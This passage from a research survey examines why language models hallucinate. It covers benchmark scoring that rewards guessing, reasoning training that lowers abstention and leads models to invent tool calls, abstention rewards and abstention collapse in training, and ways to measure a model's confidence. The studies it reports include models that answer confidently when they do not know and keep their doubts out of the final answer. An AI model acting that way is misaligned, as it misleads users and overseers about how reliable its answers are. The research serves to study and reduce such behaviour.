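Here |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, which is 364 for a birthday. The 2 comes from the two valid replies to each question, the right date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance and shrinks as the data grow.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples, the formula gives a minimum of 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the formula subtracts about 90 percentage points for the small sample, so the minimum is negative and gives no information.

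Singletons indicate how much the training data leave out, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model may well have memorised the singletons themselves. But if an example is removed from the training set at random and its fact was a singleton, the remaining data no longer contain that fact. The share of singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next question concerns a fact the model has never seen, and those are the questions it gets wrong.

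The lower bound on the error rate is nearly exact in this setting, because Kalai and colleagues also give an efficient training procedure whose error rate stays below sr plus 13/√N. They cite later experiments that largely support the relationship between sr and the error rate.

### What the result leaves out

Several of the assumptions are unrealistic, though most of them make the bound too low. Real training text contains falsehoods, and a real fact can be worded in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. They also assume that training and test questions come from the same distribution, which they admit is unrealistic.

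More importantly, the theorem covers only calibrated, pretrained models. People mostly use models after further training, which can teach a model to decline to answer and so break the calibration that the proof needs. The theorem explains where false statements come from, but it doesn't show that a model with further training has to make them.

It is also uninformative about facts that appear often. Country capitals have a singleton rate near zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references should also have a low rate, since publications tend to be mentioned on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such a list less reliably than a database does.

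Kalai and colleagues illustrate errors from poor models with an old type of program that predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the program cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. It will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Letter counting is a modern example, because models receive tokens rather than letters. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials.

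### Why a model should guess on a test

Further training could teach a model to decline to give birthdays it never learned. But most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a mistake or an abstention. With no penalty for errors, the answering rule given earlier has a threshold of zero, so always guessing gives a model the best expected score.

Suppose two models correctly answer the same 600 of 1,000 questions. On the other 400, one abstains and the other guesses, getting 40 right. The model that guesses scores 64% and the one that abstains scores 60%, although the first made 360 errors and the second made none. On a four-option test such as MMLU, a random guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

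Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks taken from four leaderboards in mid-2025, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). Nine gave no credit, or virtually none, for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

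Results from two OpenAI models show how much a single accuracy figure can leave out. Kalai and colleagues tested both on the SimpleQA questions, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make a best guess.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
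| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini when only accuracy counts, but GPT-5-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.08 points. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered an additional 61.7% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. It was right on roughly one in eleven of the questions it had previously declined, which suggests that it had been declining the right ones.

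The comparison also counts against the strongest version of the argument from incentives. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though it was less accurate on this test, so developers don't decide everything by leaderboard scores. Kalai and colleagues show what the tests reward, but they do not measure how much hallucination would fall if the tests changed.

### Putting the scoring rule in the question

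They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. A question might end with a note that a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1, and the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. Penalizing errors is an old idea, but the penalty is usually applied only during grading, so the model cannot take it into account when answering. An open rubric lets the model decide whether to guess or abstain based on the harm a wrong answer would do.

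The four-model case study mentioned earlier tests whether this would encourage developers to adopt the safeguard of withholding an answer when two attempts disagree. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| | Scoring not mentioned | With safeguard | Told to guess | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 50% | 51% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 49% | 51% |
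| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 46% | 47% |

On an ordinary test, the safeguard lowers every model's accuracy, so a developer who judges by accuracy would reject it. When the scoring rule is stated, the safeguard raises every score, even when errors carry no penalty. The comparison in the last column slightly favors the safeguard, though, because the researchers changed it to pick the better of the two answers, since abstaining is pointless when models are instructed to guess.

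Open rubrics also showed the overconfidence noted earlier. At the two higher penalties, all four unaided models scored worse than they would have by abstaining on every question. Putting a scoring rule in the prompt can reveal this problem, but fixing it takes further training or a better signal.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found a similar problem with factual questions about little-known subjects. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions and got 53.3% of those answers wrong. They also tested a prompt that offered 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for abstaining, asked for a confidence figure, and included five principles of honest communication. With that prompt, the model answered 56.4% of the questions and got 35.5% of those answers wrong.

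That is a clear improvement, but under that scoring rule an answer is worthwhile only if it is more than 70% likely to be right. The prompt scored about 0.34 points per question, less than the 0.40 for never answering. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when unsure scored about 0.45, even though it made the model withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right. The plain instruction also had erratic effects, making Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, abstain on 99.8% of the questions.

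### Reasoning training and the habit of answering

Since late 2024, developers have trained many models to write out long chains of reasoning, usually by rewarding them when the final answer matches a known solution. Reasoning helps models recall facts they have learned, as the first section described, but it seems to make them worse at recognising when not to answer.

*AbstentionBench* measures how often models abstain on more than 35,000 questions that they should not answer, drawn from 20 datasets. Some questions have a false premise or no known answer. Others lack essential information, including maths problems from which the researchers deleted details needed for a solution. Two reasoning models abstained an average of 24% less often than the ordinary models they were built from. The drop also appeared in maths and science, which reasoning training targets.

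Raising the limit on one model's reasoning from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy on solvable maths problems, but its abstention on unsolvable ones stayed flat or fell. The model often made up the missing information instead. Its reasoning frequently contained doubts that users who read only the final answer would not have seen. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but still fail to abstain.

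The average covers only two pairs of models, both from early 2025, and a small model did the grading, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample. But the researchers also followed Tülu 3 through each stage of its training and found a result consistent with the average, as abstention fell at the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. A system prompt listing situations in which to abstain improved abstention in both kinds of model.

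A similar problem affects models that use tools, such as a search engine or a booking system. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools. They supplied either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right reply is to say that the tool is missing. The table gives the share of replies in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made up a tool or used the irrelevant one.

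| | No tool supplied | Irrelevant tool supplied | Reward on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to use tools without reasoning first | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason and then use tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training the same model only on school maths problems, without tools, also raised both rates. Its ability to follow instructions in general barely changed, so it hadn't simply become worse at following them. Every problem in the maths set has a number for an answer, and any reply without the right number earns zero reward. Ravikumar plausibly suggests that this teaches the model to always answer, even when it should decline.

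Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is most closely linked to the increase. Their comparison doesn't fully isolate that step, because the model that reasoned also learned the training task much better. It may have made up more tools partly because it had learned more thoroughly to call tools. The effect also varies a lot between models. Turning on reasoning mode in the newer Qwen3-32B raised the first rate only from 5.1% to 8.8%.

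Fixing the behaviour afterwards was difficult. Explicitly telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest replies lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's reward on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Rewards for abstaining

If rewarding only correct answers teaches models to guess, an obvious remedy is to reward abstentions more than errors. *TruthRL* (2025) does this by scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1. The training method samples a group of replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it can favor abstentions over errors only if abstentions score higher.

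*TIAR* (2026) points out that these values fix the threshold for answering at 50%, however hard the questions are. *TIAR* instead adjusts the reward for abstaining to the model's success rate on each question. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

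Other results are less encouraging. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B three times with each of four versions of such a reward. They scored the results on trivia questions using thresholds of 65% and 85%, where never answering would score zero. The untrained model, told the threshold, answered 79% of the questions and averaged −0.141. The trained versions answered between 28% and 46% and averaged between −0.027 and 0.009. Training removed most of the harmful guessing, but the trained models didn't clearly score better than never answering, and the differences between the four versions were too small to distinguish from noise. The separate answer selector described earlier scored 0.042.

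Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions, so a larger run might do better. They also identify a weakness in the method, which is that the model learns nothing about a higher threshold when every reply in a group attempts an answer. The reward deducts the threshold from each attempt, right or wrong, so raising it lowers every score in the group by the same amount and leaves the differences from the average unchanged. The model can learn about the higher threshold only from groups that contain both answers and abstentions.

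### How training can end in silence

The opposite failure is a model that stops answering altogether. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when a model still gets most questions wrong. If an error scores −1 and an abstention scores 0, a group of eight replies with six errors and two abstentions has an average reward of −0.75. The abstentions are above that average, so training reinforces them. If this happens on most questions, the model stops answering before it has found the correct answers that would have brought a higher reward.

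Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a model may not recover. Let a be the probability that it answers, controlled by an internal number v so that a = σ(v), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If an answer has probability q of being correct and an error costs L, the expected gain from answering is m = q − L(1 − q). Developers also add a penalty, of strength β, that is meant to hold the model near its starting point v₀. The combined push on v is

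a(1 − a) × [m − β(v − v₀)]

The factor a(1 − a) multiplies both the reward and the pull back to the starting point. It is about 0.11 at a = 0.88 but only about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so as the model stops answering, the reward and the pull that should bring it back both weaken.

This does harm because the model can also stop answering questions it usually gets right, since it handles different questions with much of the same internal machinery. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 4.5 and abstaining scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. If the model is right 60% of the time on average, answering everything loses 1.2 points per question, and training lowers its shared tendency to answer. The model can then stop answering even a question it gets right 90% of the time, where answering would gain 0.45 points on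 average. The average reward still rises from below zero towards zero, so anyone watching the training curve sees steady improvement.

A common way of processing rewards makes the problem worse by dividing each group's scores by their standard deviation. If seven of eight replies abstain and one is wrong, the wrong one gets about −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. A correct reply in its place would get +2.65. With a penalty of 4.5, the confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining therefore falls from 82% to 50%.

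Che and colleagues saw the collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, it stopped answering questions it could still solve. Their proofs cover simplified systems, not ordinary transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, so the evidence for real models comes from a few small experiments. Terven and colleagues' models answered fewer questions after training but did not stop answering entirely.

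The proposed fix removes abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence c, for which it receives a reward of 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is correct with probability q, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to c is 2(q − c), which always moves c towards q and doesn't fade just because c is near zero. The confidence threshold for abstaining is then set at deployment. In the experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration.

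### Questions that no consistent program can always answer

*On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico et al., 2024) uses the theory of computation to argue that AI needs to be able to say "I don't know." The paper calls a program consistent if it answers a problem correctly in every equivalent wording. Its theorem concerns collections of simple arithmetic problems that some program can answer without error when each problem has one fixed wording. Any program that always answers and accepts every equivalent wording will be wrong infinitely often on these collections, even with unlimited time and memory.

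In one example, a patient can receive a drug at two rates and needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest time. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, the answer is to use the faster one for two seconds. But the question can also describe each rate with a computer program that prints its digits one by one. If all the digits checked so far match, the rates may be equal, or a later digit may show that one is faster. Roughly speaking, for any solver that has to answer at some point, there is a pair of rates that differ only after the last digit it checked.

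A program can avoid these errors by working for a set number of minutes and then either giving a correct answer with a proof or saying "I don't know". With more time, it can answer any problem in the collection that has a single solution. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no method can detect the errors with better than 50% reliability on all inputs. This doesn't rule out the calibrated confidence described earlier, which only needs to be right on average over the questions people ask.

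The theorem applies only loosely to current language models, because they don't answer every rewording consistently. Ravikumar, who relies on the theorem to argue for reform, accepts that they fall outside its formal class. The theorem also gives no error rate, since "infinitely often" could still be rare. The failing questions that Bastounis and colleagues can write down can be slightly longer than the program itself, which for a large model would be far more than anyone could type, although they prove that shorter ones exist. *Two mathematical perspectives on AI hallucinations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this result and Kalai's complementary, but Kalai's concerns facts missing from the data, such as a birthday, while this one concerns problems like the drug example, which contain everything needed for an answer but which no solver that has to stop can always get right.

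### Larger models and web search

Larger models and web search solve part of this problem. Larger models generally store more facts, search supplies facts that no model stores, and Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. When an answer is easy to find online, searching for it is better than abstaining.

Making a model larger doesn't lower the floor, however, because the bound holds for any method of learning from the same data. More data would turn some singletons into repeated facts, but would also add new facts that appear only once. Larger models also don't seem more likely to abstain. *AbstentionBench* found almost no difference in abstention between versions of Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Those models date from 2024, and much of the test concerns unanswerable questions rather than gaps in one model's knowledge, so the finding may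 not hold for today's largest models.

Web search extends a model's knowledge boundary, but some facts aren't on any web page, including many birthdays and most of what happens inside a company. A model also has to recognise when to search. In the test with the acronym PGGB, the chatbots either had no access to the web or didn't use it. The news audits showed that a model may also repeat a bad source if it finds nothing better. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model that answers 95% of a test correctly using search still scores higher by guessing at the other 5%.

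### Changing how tests score abstention

Ravikumar proposes four changes to benchmarks:

- Score correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, and publish the ranking at a range of penalties.
- Report how often each model abstains next to its accuracy.
- Include questions where abstaining is right, such as asking for the current time when the model has no clock.
- Report calibration error and the Brier score.

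He applies the new scoring to published SimpleQA results for eight models from 2024. The table shows four of them, with scores in points per 100 questions.

| | Questions answered | Answered correctly | Score, L = 1 | Score, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 90.8% | 42.7% | −5.4 | −53.5 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0% | 38.2% | −22.6 | −83.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.0% | 28.9% | −7.2 | −43.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 25.0% | 5.7% | −13.6 | −32.9 |
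| Never answering | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second of the eight models on accuracy but sixth when each error deducts a point. When each error deducts 2 points, Claude 3 Sonnet ranks first, though it answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, and a program that never answers beats all eight. That ranking is right for a user who faces that penalty but useless as a guide to which model knows most, which is why Ravikumar wants a range of penalties instead of a single one.

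Some difficulties are practical. About 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors, and a model that sensibly abstains on one of them would score lower than one that gives the incorrect official answer. The scheme works for short answers but not yet for essays or long conversations, where much of the unreliability occurs. A model may also abstain more often for speakers of some languages. Ravikumar's example is medical questions in Swahili, where abstaining is right if the model lacks the knowledge but unfair if it would have answered equally hard questions in English. He therefore asks for abstention rates by group, along with accuracy on the questions the model answered for each group.

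Scoring reform may not be necessary, since companies have already taught their models to abstain more without it. Ravikumar accepts that they have made progress but conjectures that it will stall on questions where the model gives wrong answers with high confidence. He says he would change his mind if a model trained without any scoring reform had an error rate under 10% on a suitable abstention test.

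Customers' preferences may matter more than benchmarks. Slashdot's *OpenAI Says Models Programmed To Make Stuff Up Instead of Admitting Ignorance*, quoting The Register, notes that a guess can produce a superficially suitable answer. A user who doesn't check a wrong answer will never find out that it was wrong, but "I don't know" disappoints immediately. If people prefer chatbots that always answer, a company that trains on their ratings will reward guessing, whatever the benchmarks measure. WildBench's instructions, written to reflect what helps real users, already rank an unhelpful reply below a flawed one. New scoring rules would at least help a hospital or law office find a more careful model, but they cannot make the general public want one.

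## How well models can tell what they know

Premise 5 of the argument was that models can provide a usable signal of doubt. A model trained to guess may rarely write "I don't know", but a tester can still look for doubt in its probabilities, its internal activity or its other answers. These methods sometimes give conflicting results for the same answer.

### Ways to read a model's confidence

The cheapest method is to read the probability that the network gave its answer. On a multiple-choice question this is one number, since the answer is a single token such as "2". The raw number is usually too high, so researchers apply a correction called temperature scaling. They divide the network's score zₖ for each option by a number τ, which they choose using questions with known answers, and only then turn the scores into probabilities:

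P(k) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

If one of four options has a logit 4 higher than each of the others, its probability is 95% at temperature τ = 1 and 47% at τ = 4.1. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed τ = 4.1 for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on hard factual questions.

This method works badly for models that reason before answering. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that once a model has named option C in its reasoning, it will give "C" a high probability in the final answer, even if it expressed doubts while reasoning. They also couldn't get usable probabilities from DeepSeek's models or OpenAI's o3.

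A tester can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability the model assigns to "true". Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced this signal, called P(True), in 2022, along with P(IK), an estimate, made before the model answers, of whether it knows the answer. Large models of the time were fairly well calibrated on suitably worded questions. Later results for smaller models are less encouraging. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026), releasing every answer with a raw P(True) above 75% scored worse than never answering.

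Asking the model for a percentage is simpler than using a probe and works with any chatbot. The figures tend to be coarse because models round numbers, as people do. In tests by Michael and colleagues, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% more than nine times in ten. Probes, like the one that recognised "Volvo Buses" as the right answer, need labelled examples and access to the model's internal states, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

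Agreement among repeated answers needs only the model's text. The best-known version is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford published in *Nature* in 2024. Here is the simplest form of it, with invented replies to the question of where Oasis played their first gig:

1. Ask the question ten times, with enough randomness for the replies to differ. Suppose the model replies "The Boardwalk" four times, "It was the Boardwalk" twice, "They first played at the Boardwalk" once, "The Haçienda" twice and "King Tut's" once.
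2. Group the replies by meaning. A second model compares them, and two replies belong together if each implies the other, given the question. This leaves groups of 7, 2 and 1.
3. Divide by ten to get the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), which is 0.80.
5. Compare the result with a cut-off chosen on labelled questions. Ten replies with one meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give 2.30.

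Without the second step, the five wordings would give 1.47, and the model would look much less sure than it is.

Semantic entropy is good at detecting arbitrary guesses, such as a birthday that changes each time the model is asked, but it misses errors that the model repeats, such as Gemma's usual answer that BMW makes the Volvo B58. Asking ten times also takes roughly ten times as much computation.

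### Familiar names

Some signals of whether a model knows something arise before it answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal features that led one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to answer or decline. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for well-known people suppressed that group, and the model answered that he plays basketball. The group stayed active for Michael Batkin, a name that belongs to nobody famous, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

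The mechanism fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and allowed the model to reply that it didn't know. The model named a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. They think the familiar name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a specific paper of his.

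On average, a model's familiarity with a subject still helps predict whether it knows a fact about it. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts from popular Wikipedia pages better than facts from little-read ones. But a model can be familiar with a subject and still not know a particular fact about it. Familiarity will mislead most on obscure details about famous people, where a false answer also sounds most plausible. The evidence for the mechanism comes from one model and a small number of prompts, and the researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

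### Whether models act on their confidence

A tester may find a signal in a model that the model never uses. To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. They first recorded each model's confidence on 1,000 of these questions without an option to abstain. Then they asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. In the new prompt, they recommended caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one.

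GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second, it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its confidence in the first round predicted these abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, the question's wording or the availability of relevant documents. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

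GPT-4o's abstentions followed its confidence only loosely, though, and did little for accuracy. It abstained on more than half of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%, compared with about 63.7% if it had abstained at random. On the questions used for calibration, the model's probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90. Using a signal that good to choose the same number of questions to answer should give an accuracy of around 90%.

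To test whether confidence affects abstention, Kumaran and colleagues directly changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged the model's internal activity over 25 questions on which it was confident and over 25 on which it was not, and took the difference. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they shifted its activity most strongly towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when they shifted it most strongly towards high confidence.

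They attribute 67% of this effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. This evidence is weaker than it appears. They selected the 50 questions by how far the model's best answer led the abstention option, so the difference they added may partly reflect a readiness to abstain. Their measure of shifted confidence also includes the probability of choosing to abstain, which is very close to the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

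In the last part of the study, the prompt stated a threshold T and told the model to abstain if its confidence was lower. GPT-4o abstained more as T rose. With C for its confidence in per cent, and leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was

T* = 1.80 × C − 97.6

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have T* = C, but when GPT-4o was 80% confident, it already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. This caution is the opposite of the overconfidence that Kalai and colleagues found with stated penalties. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because it described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which is worth more than a plain "I don't know".

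How models responded to thresholds also depended on the wording of the prompt. Under the original prompt, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left out a Llama model because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second round.

Stated confidence was partly separate from the answer probabilities as a signal. It was worse at separating correct answers from wrong ones, yet it improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. Probes of Gemma's activity just before it answered could predict both kinds of confidence, but they separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of the answer probabilities. This contrasts with the hidden knowledge that Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found, but both results may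 be right, because their probe assessed a proposed answer, whereas these probes read the network before it had produced any answer.

### Too sure on hard questions

A stated percentage is the confidence signal users can read most easily. Michael and colleagues tested it in 11 models from 2024 and 2025, and they registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable analyses afterwards. The questions covered general knowledge, science, logic and reading, and in one set, the models judged answers that somebody else had supplied. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

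The gap varied a lot with difficulty. Models were underconfident on science questions and reading passages, where most of them did very well. They were overconfident on law-school logic puzzles, where average accuracy was 58.6%, and when judging supplied answers, about half of which were false.

Because these question sets differ in more than difficulty, Michael and colleagues built a new test, LifeEval, that varies difficulty alone. A model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, then estimates the age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. With a margin of 1 year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, it averaged 80.5%, compared with 92.0%. Stated confidence rose by only 46 percentage points between the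 two margins, while the true probability rose by 82.

Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard–easy effect. Vanity isn't needed to explain it, because a noisy confidence estimate that responds too little to difficulty will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. For anyone using confidence as a boundary signal, overconfidence on hard questions is the worse error, since those questions are the most likely to lie outside the boundary.

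Models trained to reason did much better on LifeEval:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Average true probability | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated figures that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

Claude Haiku 3, a chat model from 2024, gave an average probability of 79.8%, while the true probability was 53.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 53.4%, and the true probability was 53.8%.

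Reasoning helps on LifeEval, yet *AbstentionBench* found that reasoning models abstain less often than they should. Both can be true because stating a probability and deciding whether to answer are different tasks, and a model can get better at one and worse at the other. LifeEval also has little to do with gaps in a model's knowledge, since nobody knows when a given person will die. The margin of error in the question is a clue to how hard it is, while a question about an obscure singer's record label gives no such clue.

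The researchers also dropped 54 replies in which a model hedged with words such as "maybe", because they had no rule for scoring such replies, and kept only the questions for which every model gave a usable reply. These exclusions cut the logic puzzles from 230 to 86. The averages therefore omit some of the most honest expressions of doubt.

### A threshold in the prompt

If models followed a stated threshold, a developer could set how cautious they are by changing a number. Moon tested this with trivia questions on 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The test used the open rubric that Kalai and colleagues proposed, in the version where the score for abstaining equals the threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

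| Average abstention rate | No scoring rule | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a confidence threshold of 75%, naming abstention as an allowed reply raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points when abstention was named as an allowed reply and by 5.5 points when it wasn't, so if anything the models abstained slightly less when they needed more certainty to answer.

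An abstention rate of 93% has little room to rise, which could hide a real effect of the higher threshold. Without the added line, however, the rate had plenty of room to rise and still fell. Some other open models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line in place, and the higher threshold raised their rates by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A second check applies to single questions. If a model's belief about its answer stays the same, raising the threshold can turn an answer into an abstention but never the reverse. Without the added line, the models broke this rule on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version broke it on 40.1%. Other changes in wording affected abstention far more than the threshold number did. The models abstained 55% of the time when they were permitted to abstain but given no threshold, and 35% and 10% of the time under two paraphrases of the 75%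 rule.

The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer with a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%" and asking whether to give the answer. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Some of them relied partly on their own view instead of the stated probability, which makes the result harder to interpret. Qwen3-14B, a somewhat larger model from Alibaba, scored 0.46, but when it had to decide about its own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased its abstention rate by only 3.4 points.

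GPT-4o and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did respond to stated thresholds, although not accurately. These models are much larger than most of those Moon tested. The prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used also told the model to choose an answer, silently rate its probability, and then compare that rating with the threshold. Nobody has yet tested whether model size or these instructions matter more. For the small models, a high abstention rate shows that the prompt allowed them to abstain, but reveals little about whether they could identify when to do so.

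### A threshold outside the model

Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. In Moon's version, the model answers every question and then judges its own answer through P(True). Isotonic regression, the relabelling method described earlier, converts that score into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. The software releases the answer only if this estimate exceeds the threshold, so raising the threshold can never release more answers.

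The table compares this with the models' own decisions, made with the added line, on the same 500 questions. The gain is how much the average score per question exceeds the score for never answering. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and an abstention scores the threshold.

| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 75% | Threshold 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered, model decides | 7% | 9% | 8% |
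| Answered, outside threshold | 46% | 17% | 4% |
| Correct among answered, model decides | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Correct among answered, outside threshold | 71% | 82% | 89% |
| Gain, model decides | 0.025 | 0.008 | −0.005 |
| Gain, outside threshold | 0.092 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Gain if it released only correct answers | 0.237 | 0.119 | 0.047 |

With the outside threshold, coverage finally changes with the number. At 50%, the outside threshold clearly beats the models' own decisions, mostly because it releases many more answers. At 75% the two are too close to tell apart, and at 90% both score within 0.01 of never answering. The last row shows what a perfect signal could achieve. P(True) achieved 39% of that at 50%, 10% at 75% and only 2% at 90%. For these small models, P(True) helps filter out poor guesses but is nearly useless for identifying answers that are almost certainly right.

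The labels used for the conversion came from the same set of questions, which favours the outside threshold. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, which contains general trivia, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many little-known subjects, it released 29% of the answers at a threshold of 75% and scored lower than never answering would have. When fitted on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, it was too cautious, which did less harm. The number of labelled questions also matters. For one model at 75%, a conversion fitted on 100 questions scored lower than never answering, while one fitted on 200 scored higher.

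### Accuracy and awareness in current models

The strongest commercial models are far larger than Moon's, and outsiders mostly have to judge them by their replies. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to answer only if confident and states that abstaining is better than being wrong.

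A grading model then sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). If the right figure is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly correct. With N for the total, the test reports three measures:

Accuracy = c / N

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score uses the earlier scoring rule with a penalty of L = 1, so a model that never answers scores 0. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean that 86% of the model's answers are false.

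In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which drops questions that had become too easy and corrects faulty ones. It lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so the model answered 22 of every 100 questions wrongly, or 69% of the 32 it did not get right.

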